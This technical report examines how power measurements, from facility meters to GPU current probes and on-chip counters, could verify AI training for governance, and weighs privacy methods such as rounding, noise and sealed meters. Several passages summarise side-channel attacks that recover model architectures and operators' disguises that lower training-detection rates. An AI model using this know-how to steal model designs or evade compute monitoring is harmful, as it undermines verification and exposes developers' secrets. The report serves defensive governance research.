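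The MFU is the duty cycle multiplied by the fraction of their peak rate that the chips reach while computing. Chips that compute for 70% of each step at 57% of their peak rate therefore have an MFU of 40%. The duty cycle is also only indirect evidence of the parallelism strategy. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) estimates a job's step time and duty cycle from the amount of arithmetic, the speed of the chips and network, and the volume of messages that the parallelism plan requires. Many combinations of these inputs could produce the same step time and duty cycle, so measuring those two numbers would not be enough to identify the plan.

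## What a probe on a single GPU reveals

A current probe clamped around one GPU's supply cable measures the current to a single chip and can take millions of readings a second, whereas a facility meter measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips and mostly shows what they do at the same time. The probe's detailed readings can let a verifier recognize training within seconds, but they may also expose parts of the model's design.

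### A current probe on one H200

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second.

Most of the traces came from 17 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model produced ten traces during inference and ten during each of three kinds of training: training every parameter, training only a small set of added parameters, and processing several small batches before each update. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI loads, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

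The probe responds only to current that fluctuates more than 34 times a second, so it does not measure average power or directly record a training cycle that lasts a second. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered slow cycles by calculating the strength of the fast fluctuations in each two-millisecond interval. A verifier would need a second instrument to measure energy or FLOP per joule.

The classifier reduces each trace to 30 numbers. Of these, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and the other eight describe its timing, including how much of the trace is quiet and how often the pattern repeats. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, first classifies the load as AI or not, and then as training or inference. It was right for 97% of traces from models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for answering "training" every time.

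Almost all of the signal from AI work lay below about 20 kHz, so most of the ten million readings a second were unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the data 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%.

The 97% figure applies to fairly controlled conditions. All the traces came from one chip. The inference workloads only processed prompts and did not generate text, though generating text is a large part of what a real service does. Every training trace also contained at least one complete update. If a frontier run took six seconds per update, a five-second trace could not contain a complete one, so the verifier would have to record for longer.

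Accuracy also falls when the operator tries to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four methods of disguise, each time with a classifier trained on examples of the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training traces for three methods and 48–88% for the fourth. An additional test raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

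### Why the optimizer update stands out

The optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters, is the easiest part of training to recognize. In most of Gargiulo and Kulp's training runs, the GPU processed 4,096 tokens at a time. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the forward and backward passes take about 25,000 FLOP per parameter. A typical optimizer needs only a dozen or so, but it must read every parameter from memory, along with its gradient and usually some running averages, and write the results back.

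The chip's arithmetic units spend most of the update waiting for memory. The current fluctuates less, and the remaining fluctuation is mostly at low frequencies, which appears in the trace as a short, deep dip. Inference has no update, so it shows no such dip. Gargiulo and Kulp offer the memory limit as the expected explanation but did not test it separately.

The dip would be much harder to see in a frontier run. Suppose an optimizer moves 20 bytes per parameter. Updating a 14-billion-parameter model on one H200, whose memory can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, takes about 60 milliseconds. If Meta had divided the update of Llama 3 405B evenly among 16,384 H100s, each would have handled about 25 million parameters and finished in roughly 0.15 milliseconds, far less than the classifier's two-millisecond intervals. The chips in such a run also pause to exchange gradients, and a detector might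 be able to look for those pauses instead, but nobody has tested this with a probe.

### Comparing a trace with declared work

A classifier of this kind must learn from examples of training. Scher and Thiergart propose avoiding this requirement by recording approved work as a baseline and looking for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on an H200 using a similar probe that was read about 200,000 times a second. The recordings total 23.4 hours and cover a small language model with 168 million parameters.

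Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of the declared work, which was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random points and gives a high score to any example that only a few splits separate from the rest. Kimpson then used a second set of recordings of declared work to set a threshold that about 5% of the five-second windows in that set would exceed. The monitor scored a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

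Kimpson ran the monitor on a day of recordings in which training episodes of 5 to 240 seconds interrupted the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that could be scored. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, so the median delay of 3.0 seconds is based on the other 141.

The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The GPU generated text for less than half an hour. No alarm occurred in that time, which is too short to rule out a rate of up to six false alarms an hour on a busy chip. The test day included no prompt reading.

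The monitor is only as good as its reference recordings, and they can fail in two ways:

- A declared activity is missing from both sets of recordings. When Kimpson left out idling and prompt reading, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of idle time. This is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.
- The threshold is too high, because the second set contains an activity that the first lacks. With idling only in the second set, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Training that found its way into either set could blind the monitor in the same silent way.

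A verifier can look for silent failure by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all such training, while the blinded one flagged only 0.17%. This check isn't conclusive because a monitor may flag obvious training and still miss training that resembles the declared work. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to witness the reference recordings. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a short reference from a single run flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days.

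An alarm shows that the work was undeclared, but not whether it was training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, and an operator that serves many models would need a reference for each kind of work.

Kimpson also refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on their published traces and applied it to the new recordings. The version trained only on honest work wrongly flagged 2.4% of prompt reading, but missed one of three disguised training runs completely. The version hardened against disguises caught all three, but also classified every window of honest prompt reading as training. The two teams' equipment differed somewhat, so this isn't a clean replication, but the results suggest that 97% accuracy in one setup is a poor guide to how often a classifier will wrongly flag honest work in another,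 even on the same model of chip.

### Using the chip's own sensors

A verifier could also do without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters that NVIDIA's management software provides. The counters cover power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip is and how much data it exchanges with the rest of the server. The team collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the Blackwell-generation B200.

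The classifier was right for 98.2% of 30-second windows and nearly as often for five-second windows. When one type of GPU was left out of the training data, accuracy on that type was above 99%. One reading a second is far too slow to follow the phases of a training step, but the nine counters measure things that a current probe can't, such as how much memory the job occupies.

Disguised training was harder to detect, as it was with the probe. The methods hardest to detect used knowledge of the classifier's internal workings, and they cut detection to 43–87% when the classifier had not seen that method before. Detection stayed at 99.6% or higher when disguised training was spread over several GPUs, although the largest of these tests used only eight GPUs.

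The results hold only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company monitoring its customers can usually assume they are, because the customers don't control the system that reads the counters. A government monitoring the cloud company can't assume this and would need three protections that Rahman and Tajdari list: a way of reading the counters that the operator can't alter, a digital signature on the readings that also prevents reuse of old ones, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. All three depend on security features in the chip or its firmware. A verifier using its own probe doesn't need these protections, but someone has to install the probe and keep the operator from interfering with it.

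| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Current probe | Current probe | Nine counters on the chip |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 200,000 | 1 |
| Hardware | One H200 | One H200 | Nine GPU types, up to eight GPUs together |
| What the detector learns from | Training, inference and non-AI work | Declared work only | Training, inference and non-AI work |
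| What the verifier must trust | The probe | The probe and the reference recordings | The chip's sensors and everything that handles their readings |

### Recovering a model's design

Rahman and Tajdari call their counters privacy-preserving because the counters don't give access to a model's parameters, data or code. But security researchers have shown that power readings can reveal a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. They call this kind of unintended leak a side channel.

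The closest forerunner of the verifier's probe was an attack in which Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered the architecture of neural networks from the magnetic signal around a GPU's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, 2022). *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this attack took at least 47,000 readings a second, and Kimpson's probe takes four times as many.

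DeepTheft used the energy counter of an Intel processor and involved no GPU. Two later attacks targeted GPUs. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) read power and temperature through NVIDIA's management software, while *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) picked up radio emissions with an antenna. All three observed inference, not training.

| Attack | Measurement | What it recovered | Accuracy | What the attacker needed beforehand |
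|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Energy of an Intel processor, 1,000 readings a second | Sequence of layers and their settings | 99.75% for the sequence, 99.6% for the settings | A place on the same machine, permission to query the model, and 50,000 labelled traces from other models |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40, 7 readings a second for two minutes | Model family, number of layers and of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) | 89% on average for the family of a language model, 96–100% for layers and heads | A share of the same GPU, a list of candidate models and labelled traces of each |
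| Xiao and colleagues | Radio emissions near 5 GHz from five consumer GPUs, usually from a meter away | Sequence of layers and their settings | 97.6% for layer types, 94.0% for settings | Labelled traces from thousands of other designs, preferably on the same GPU model |

Energon's high accuracy figures come from a test in which Chaudhuri and colleagues had it choose among eight published language models from four families. Half of the models belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. The method matches a trace to a known model and could not describe a new one. It still identified the family with 89% accuracy when other programs ran on the same GPU. NVIDIA responded that customers should disable these readings for more sensitive uses.

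Xiao and colleagues solved a harder problem, because the 260 designs in their test were new to the attacker. The attacker had no prior information about the model, though its layer types and their settings had to appear somewhere in the training data. The 97.6% is the share of moments in a trace that their program matched to the right type of layer, so brief layers count for little. Counted by layer, the reconstructed sequence needed corrections equal to about 14% of its length.

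Their method works because a GPU's memory traffic changes the strength of its radio emissions. They reduced the signal to 10,000 readings a second before analyzing it, a rate the verifier's probes can easily reach. A current probe responds to the chip's total supply current, so it might not be as accurate. But a verifier can't promise that a probe fast enough to recognize a training step is too slow to show layers.

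Taking readings less often reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Energon used two of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari rely on, at seven readings a second, and could still identify a model from a short list. An operator running an unpublished model loses much less from this than from having the model's design reconstructed.

### From one GPU to a cluster

Nobody has published a test of these methods on a large cluster, or even with one probe shared by several GPUs. The most important differences in a large cluster are that the operator divides the model among many chips and that a rack meter measures their combined power.

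Adding the chips together preserves slow patterns and blurs fast ones. If GPUs follow the same pattern but start it at slightly different times, with offsets that have a normal distribution, the share of the pattern that survives in their total is:

surviving share = exp(−2π² × f² × σ²)

Here f is the frequency of the pattern and σ is the standard deviation of the offsets. Ardestani and colleagues found offsets of milliseconds at Meta's site, so the table assumes a σ of 2 milliseconds.

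| Frequency of the pattern | Share that survives in the total |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | Nearly 100% |
| 10 Hz | 99% |
| 100 Hz | 45% |
| 200 Hz | 4% |
| 1,000 Hz | Practically none |

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of a training step differ most clearly below 200 Hz, so a fast enough meter on a rack might still separate training from inference. But it would miss most of the timing of individual layers, which often last only milliseconds. The rack's power supplies would smooth fast changes further, and ordinary rack meters are far too slow.

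A probe on one GPU avoids the blurring but picks up signals from only part of the model. Li and colleagues' 39-billion-parameter model, for example, ran with four pipeline stages and four-way tensor splitting, so each GPU handled about a sixteenth of it. An attacker with one probe would have to know how the operator had divided the model before working out the whole design. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of different GPUs, but leave that to future work.

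Readings from one GPU, however, may reveal more about the parallelism strategy than readings from a whole building. The two pipelines compared earlier, one with 4 stages and 16 slices and the other with 16 stages and 80 slices, would be hard to distinguish with a facility meter. A probe on one GPU could in principle count the bursts of work per step, 16 for the first pipeline and 80 for the second. The number of stages can then be calculated from that count and the idle share. This is an inference from how pipelines work, and no experiment has confirmed it.

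In a synchronous run, all the chips share the same cadence, so a single probe could show that a run is training and how long each step takes, but not how many other chips take part. To look for undeclared jobs, a verifier could put probes on a random sample of GPUs. If the operator can't steer work away from the probes, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of covering at least one GPU in a job that occupies 1% of the site's GPUs. This would cost far less than putting a sensor on every chip.

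False alarms would also increase with the number of probes. At Kimpson's rate of one every 8.8 hours per probe, 300 probes would raise about 34 an hour, and probes on all 16,384 GPUs of a cluster like the one that trained Llama 3 would raise nearly 1,900 an hour. A verifier would have to wait for longer or repeated alarms before investigating.

### Efficiency details that a probe can and can't show

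Recognizing training is much easier than measuring how efficiently it runs. The studies support some details in this table much better than others.

| Detail | What researchers have demonstrated | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel timing (a kernel is the program a GPU runs for one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers) | Timing and type of layers during inference, from radio emissions of consumer GPUs | Timing of single kernels during training on data-center chips |
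| Idle gaps | Quiet periods in the current of one H200, used to classify its work | The share of time lost to pipeline bubbles or slow networks |
| Precision (number format) | Its effect on the energy per operation of an A100 | Telling 8-bit from 16-bit training in a trace |
| Chip generation | Attacks on consumer GPUs work less well across generations, so the signals differ | Identifying the generation from a trace |
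| MFU | Nothing directly | An estimate from kernel timing and the model's dimensions |

Kernel timing would be the most valuable of these for judging efficiency. A verifier who knew that a layer needed 10 trillion FLOP and saw it finish in 20 milliseconds could calculate that the chip was achieving 500 trillion FLOP per second, or 51% of an H100's 16-bit peak. To know the FLOP count, the verifier would need to get the layer's dimensions from the operator or recover them from the trace, and the operator fears revealing them. Xiao and colleagues could also see which of two methods the software used for the same kind of layer. That choice affects speed, so even without the dimensions, a competitor could learn something about how well a developer has tuned its software.

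Idle gaps are easier to detect but easy to misread. Gargiulo and Kulp count a moment as quiet when the fluctuations fall below a fifth of their usual range. They didn't compare the share of quiet time with a known amount of idle time. A chip can also look quiet while it is busy moving data, as it does during the optimizer update. This confusion matters little for MFU, because the update contributes almost no arithmetic. But a verifier who treated all quiet time as waiting would overestimate how much time the operator could recover with a faster network or a better schedule.

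Numerical precision is the least certain of the properties a probe might reveal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's A100 measurements showed that the number format affects power, but a probe that doesn't record the average current misses the most direct sign of this. Faster formats also shorten each kernel, but so does a smaller layer, so kernel length alone doesn't identify the format. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded matrix multiplication in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, but they put all of it in the non-AI class and didn't test whether the classifier could tell the formats apart, so a verifier would still have to learn the format some other way.

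## How coarse the readings can be

What a meter reveals depends largely on how often it takes a reading. The first five rows of this table describe a facility meter at a site that mostly does one job, and the last row describes a current probe on a single GPU.

| Reading | Training scale | Duration | Utilization | Chip generation | Parallelism | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
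| Yearly total | A ceiling, or a threefold range if the verifier knows the chip and number format | Total running time, if the verifier knows the idle and full loads | Average MFU, if the operator declares its compute and chips | Nothing | Nothing | Strong for showing that a site did too little, weak for anything else |
| Monthly total | Same | Also rough start and end dates | Same, month by month | Nothing | Nothing | Same |
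| Hourly | Same | Start and end to within about an hour | Also the share of the site in use | Nothing | Nothing | Good for dating a run, weak as proof of training |
| Every minute | Same | Also stops of a few minutes | Also hints of changes in MFU | Nothing | Nothing | Same as hourly |
| 2 Hz | Same, or a count of steps if the operator declares the FLOP per step | Also the restarts of a particular run | Changes in step time, and so in MFU | Nothing | A cadence that many different plans could produce | Strong in simulation, untested at a real site |
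| Kilohertz, on one GPU | Nothing about the number of chips | When that chip trains | Idle gaps, perhaps the timing of kernels | Plausible but untested | Perhaps the number of pipeline slices | Good on single GPUs, untested on clusters |

A site's yearly energy total can be enough to work out how long a training run lasted. The example site with 16,384 H100s draws 16 megawatts in training and 4 when idle. If it uses 50,600 megawatt-hours in a year and was idle except for one training run, the run took 54 days. The yearly total doesn't show when the run happened, but the same arithmetic on monthly totals would give its dates to within a few days.

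The chip-generation column is nearly empty because faster readings don't help identify the chip generation. Metering a single rack instead of the whole building does help, because the rack's peak draw can rule out older chips even with hourly readings. A building-level meter can't do this even if its readings are fast.

### Totals, cadence and the gap between them

A verifier needs only total energy use to check the scale of training. A meter read once a year gives the same annual total as one read twenty times a second, and converting that total to FLOP is equally uncertain in both cases.

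Telling training from inference by its cadence takes much faster readings. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detection needed about two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A competitor could also get the step time from those readings and use it to follow changes in the run's MFU. The verifier can't avoid this by choosing a different sampling rate, because the tracker finds training by following the cadence, which is the step time expressed as a frequency.

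Readings between these two rates are a poor trade-off, because a competitor can use them to see when a run started, paused and ended, but they don't prove that the run was training. They do help check narrower claims, such as that a site shut down on an agreed date or that a declared run took place in the weeks the operator said it did, but daily readings are usually enough for those.

The 2 Hz figure comes from simulated cadences of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, and it would be lower for a slower run. In principle, readings every three seconds could just capture a six-second step, and readings every ten seconds a 20-second step, though nobody has tested a tracker at those rates. One reading a second may therefore not be coarse enough to keep an operator's step time confidential.

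### What household meters reveal at different intervals

Researchers have studied this trade-off for much longer in homes, where electricity readings can show which appliances people own and when they use them. In *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, Eibl and Engel (2015) examined edge detection, the step in which software spots an appliance switching on or off. They found that detection gets worse once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance stays on. For a kettle that runs for three minutes, this happens when readings are more than 90 seconds apart.

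If the same rule applied to data centers, detecting a 54-day training run would require a reading at least every 27 days, a ten-minute restart every five minutes, and a 0.7-second computing phase every 0.35 seconds. The tracker can use readings half a second apart because it detects a repeating pattern and doesn't need to register the start and end of each phase.

*Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023) compared 11 classifiers on British, Irish and French household records. It scored them by macro F1, which averages a classifier's success on records with an appliance and records without it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 when the two groups are the same size.

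With readings every 30 minutes, the best classifier scored 0.84 for water heaters in one French dataset and 0.73 for electric vehicles. No classifier scored above 0.58 for kettles. In tests on British homes, shortening the interval to one minute raised the average score by almost 0.1 and the strongest classifier's score by 0.15. The best score for kettles rose by 0.2.

The results for kettles and water heaters differ partly because the tests used different amounts of data. The kettle test used single days from a few British homes, while the water-heater test used a year of readings from each customer. A long record can partly make up for coarse readings, just as a day of five-minute windows reveals training runs that a single window misses.

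These scores also suggest that half-hourly readings can reveal anything that draws a lot of power for hours. *BMI* (2020), a study of fuel poverty, reports the common rule of thumb that such readings can show whether anyone is home but give no reliable information about appliances. That rule may still hold for kettles.

Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) conducted the most useful household study for choosing an interval, *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*. They started with a year of 15-minute readings from 1,589 homes in Upper Austria, of which 1,208 had complete enough records. They summed the readings over longer and longer intervals, up to seven days. At each interval, they trained classifiers to use a single week of data to infer eight facts about a household, such as whether it had a swimming pool or more than two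 residents.

They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. For homes with more than two residents, the coefficient was 0.57 with 15-minute readings and 0.54 with hourly ones. For apartments, large homes and homes with heat pumps, it fell from about 0.65 with 15-minute readings to about 0.36 with the coarsest readings.

Most of the drop in scores came as the interval between readings grew from two hours to a day. Scores hardly changed between 15 minutes and an hour, or between one day and seven. Switching from 15-minute to hourly readings therefore gives a householder almost no extra privacy. Weekly totals still revealed the size of a home, since large homes use more electricity all year, but detecting a swimming pool depended more on frequent readings.

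Data centers probably have plateaus too, but at different intervals. Homes have a daily routine, so intervals of a few hours matter a great deal. A training run repeats a cycle every few seconds for weeks, with only occasional stops, so lengthening the interval from one minute to 15 would hide little except some restarts.

The comparison also fails in more serious ways. A kettle and a water heater draw different amounts of power for different lengths of time, whereas a data center can use the same chips for training and inference. Householders also aren't trying to fool the classifier. A score of 0.8 may be good enough for an advertiser, but a government would want far better evidence before accusing another government of breaking a treaty.

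Researchers also have hardly any labelled load curves from large AI sites, but they have data from thousands of labelled households. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* found that classifiers couldn't learn an appliance's pattern from a small number of homes, and that adding homes helped more than adding more data from each home.

Households and AI developers also have different information to protect. For a household, a longer interval between readings hides behavior, and the monthly total is on the bill anyway. For an AI developer, the total itself can be sensitive, because dividing the declared compute by total electricity use gives the hardware's efficiency, no matter how long the readings are averaged over.

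### Ruling out 10²⁶ FLOP with a total

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP illustrates how much a verifier can learn from total energy use alone. The limit has a precedent in US Executive Order 14110, which, as Kimpson and colleagues note, temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a site has only H100s, trains with 16-bit numbers and has a trustworthy meter on its IT load. The verifier doesn't trust the operator's MFU, so it assumes 100%.

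1. At their peak of about 940 billion FLOP per joule, H100s need at least 1.06 × 10¹⁴ joules to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 29 gigawatt-hours (GWh).
2. A site that has used less than 29 GWh can't have reached the limit, so the verifier can clear it without knowing anything about its software.
3. An honest site with an MFU of 40% has performed only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time it has used 29 GWh. From then on, the verifier can't clear it, although it would need about 74 GWh to reach the limit.

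Llama 3 405B would only just pass, since its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 28 GWh at an MFU of 40%, and the limit is 29 GWh. The test is also hardest on operators with inefficient software, because a site with an MFU of 20% would reach the limit after 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the only meter covered the whole facility and the PUE couldn't be trusted, the energy used for cooling would count as computing energy too. A site with a PUE of 1.2 and an MFU of 40% would then reach the limit after 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

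The allowance shrinks quickly if the verifier has to consider other hardware or number formats. The executive order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so anyone applying it literally would have to account for fast 8-bit arithmetic. The table's last column assumes that the honest site uses H100s and 16-bit numbers at an MFU of 40%.

| What the verifier allows for | Energy limit | Compute at which the honest site reaches it |
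|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, MFU of at most 60% | 49 GWh | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100s, 16-bit, any MFU | 29 GWh | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100s, 8-bit, any MFU | 15 GWh | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Vera Rubin racks, 8-bit, any MFU | About 5 GWh | About 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Confirming the chip generation is therefore more useful to both sides than reading the meter more often. A single inspection could rule out Vera Rubin racks, which would triple the allowance in the 8-bit case.

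The period each total covers also matters. Spread over a year, 29 GWh is an average of 3.3 megawatts, or about 3,150 H100s in constant use. A verifier with one figure per year can't clear any site that uses more than that, even if the site only served users. With monthly totals, the verifier could add up any four consecutive months and clear sites averaging up to 10 megawatts, assuming no run lasts longer than four months. That assumption is risky because an operator could stretch a run over eight months to get under the limit.

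Large sites fail the test quickly. The illustrative 100-megawatt site uses 29 GWh of IT energy in about two weeks. A cadence test could support its operator's claim that it only runs inference. But if the operator is openly training a smaller model, the cadence test would only confirm that training is happening, and the verifier would have to check the declared work directly, for example by rerunning samples of it.

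### Rounding the total into bands

An operator can hide its MFU by reporting energy in broad bands instead of exact figures. Suppose it declares a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s that used 29.5 GWh. With the exact total, anyone can calculate that the MFU was 40%. If the operator reports only that the energy was between 20 and 40 GWh, the calculation becomes:

- at 20 GWh, 4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6.8 × 10²⁵ = 59%
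- at 40 GWh, 4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.36 × 10²⁶ = 29%

A twofold band in energy always gives a twofold range in MFU. A competitor learns little from a range of 29–59%, because it is not much narrower than the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical. If the operator also reports its compute only as between 3 and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the implied MFU runs from 22% to 88%, a wider range than the competitor would have assumed without the readings.

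The effect of rounding depends on where the bands begin and end. If a boundary falls at exactly 29 GWh, rounding doesn't affect the threshold test, because the verifier only needs to know whether the total is above or below that figure. If a band runs from 20 to 40 GWh, the verifier can't clear any site above 20 GWh, and an honest site at 40% MFU reaches that limit after 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Running totals can undo the protection that bands provide. If the operator publishes the band its running total falls in each day, the total for a 16-megawatt run moves from the 10–20 GWh band to the 20–40 GWh band on day 53. A competitor who sees the change knows that day's total to within about 2%. The operator can avoid this by reporting once, at the end of a fixed period.

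Rounding still requires one side to trust the other. An operator that rounds its own figures could report 45 GWh as falling in the 20–40 GWh band. If the verifier's meter does the rounding, the operator has to trust that the meter doesn't pass on the exact value.

That second worry affects every method of hiding detail. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) lists data centers among the businesses whose load curves could inform competitors. It also explains that the customer may be worried about the party entitled to receive the readings. Encryption protects the readings in transit, but the verifier can still see them once they arrive.

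### Delayed totals

The operator could instead release exact totals late, perhaps six months after the period they cover. This hides whether a run is in progress and when the resulting model might be ready, but not the hardware's efficiency. Once the operator has announced the model and its training compute, the delayed total reveals the MFU as precisely as one released promptly would have.

Readings are just as informative when they arrive late, but by then the verifier may have lost the chance to intervene. At 40% MFU, the illustrative 100-megawatt site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 37 days. If the operator reports each quarter's energy use six months after the quarter ends, the figure could arrive nearly eight months after such a run had finished. That delay may be acceptable for an agreement that relies on penalties, but not for one meant to stop a dangerous model from being trained.

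The verifier also has to trust that nobody edits the record during the delay, and a cryptographic commitment can help. When the meter takes a reading, the operator gives the verifier a short code calculated from the reading and a long random number. The code reveals nothing by itself, but when the operator later discloses both numbers, the verifier can recalculate the code and detect any change. Without the random number, the verifier could try every plausible reading until one matched the code. A commitment proves only that the reading hasn't changed since it was recorded, so the original reading still has to be correct.

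### Added noise

Another approach is to add a random error to each figure before releasing it. Differential privacy gives a precise measure of how much this hides. A method M of releasing data is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighboring records D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one record as under the other. A smaller ε means more privacy. "Neighboring" means that the records differ only in whatever the method is meant to hide. If that difference can change a total by at most Δ, the method can satisfy the formula by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of:

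b = Δ ÷ ε

Suppose the operator of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run wants to hide whether its MFU was 35% or 45%. The run would use 33.7 GWh in the first case and 26.2 GWh in the second, so Δ is 7.5 GWh. With an ε of 1, the scale of the noise is also 7.5 GWh. A competitor who initially thinks the two values are equally likely could never become more than 73% sure of either.

This much noise makes the threshold test impractical. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a site at the 29 GWh limit to 5%, the verifier would have to subtract a margin of b × ln 10, or about 17 GWh, from the limit. It could then clear only sites with a published figure below 12 GWh. An honest site that had used 12 GWh, enough for 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% MFU, would pass only half the time. Rounding the readings into bands hides about as much and weakens the test far less.

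Differential privacy works best for hiding one contributor to a total that has many, because a little noise is enough to hide one household among thousands. At a data center, the figure the verifier wants is nearly the same as the one the operator wants to hide, so noise that obscures one also obscures the other. *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018) describes research that measures this trade-off between usefulness and privacy for household meters. Usefulness is measured by how far the altered readings depart from the originals, and privacy by how much information the two still share.

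Noise also averages out over repeated releases. Kimpson and colleagues point out that random meter error with an average of zero shrinks the longer the verifier watches, and so does noise added on purpose. If the operator released the same total 12 times with fresh noise, averaging would cut the error by a factor of about 3.5. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε of every release, so an operator that reports often has to add more noise each time.

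Adding noise to fast readings works no better, because enough noise to hide the training cadence would protect the step time but also leave the tracker nothing to find. The simulated meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* has random noise of about 0.5% of the average reading. In the frequency band the tracker searches, the ordinary fluctuations of a training load have about a thousand times the spectral power of this noise. The noise would have to grow about 30-fold, to roughly 16% of the average reading, just to match those fluctuations.

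As with rounding, someone has to apply the noise honestly. An operator that adds the noise itself could choose negative errors and pass them off as random. If the meter adds the noise, the operator must trust that the meter doesn't leak or store the true figure, and the verifier must trust that the operator hasn't tampered with the random number generator.

### A sealed meter that releases only a verdict

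The remaining option is to take fast readings but keep them in the building. A sealed meter would read the load twenty times a second, run the tracker internally and report once a day whether it had found training. It could also compare its running energy total with 29 GWh and report only whether the site had passed that figure. The operator's step time, interruptions and exact energy use would stay inside the device.

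This is the only alternative that preserves the evidence the cadence provides while hiding the cadence itself. It fits the scheme by Baker and colleagues, in which secured computers analyze sensor data and the operator restricts what leaves them. But it is still a proposal, and they list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers have yet to design or identify.

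Both sides must trust that the device hasn't been tampered with and has no hidden functions. The operator also needs assurance that its verdicts carry no coded information. An open design would help here too, and it shouldn't make detection much harder. When *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports detection rates for operators hiding training, it already assumes that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification.

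Limiting the meter to one message a day doesn't by itself prevent leaks. Seven yes-or-no messages are enough to convey an MFU to the nearest percentage point, so a meter rigged to send false verdicts could leak it in a week. But this would be hard to do unnoticed, because every false report of training at an inference site would start an investigation.

A verifier who receives only a verdict, without the raw readings, cannot check whether an alarm came from an oscillating power controller or apply a better detector to last year's record. The device also needs a threshold suited to its site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests setting it from the site's own readings during periods known to be free of training, or from artificial traces generated from the observed ones. With the first method, inspectors would have to confirm that those periods were free of training, because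 any training in them would raise the threshold and could hide later runs.

False alarms would be routine. If each day's test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, a hundred honest sites would produce about 37 a year. To let the two sides settle these alarms without exposing every load curve, the device could store its recent readings in encrypted form, with one key held by the operator and another by the verifier. After an alarm, they would decrypt only that day's readings, so an honest operator would keep the rest confidential. If an operator refused to use its key, the verifier would have good reason to send inspectors.
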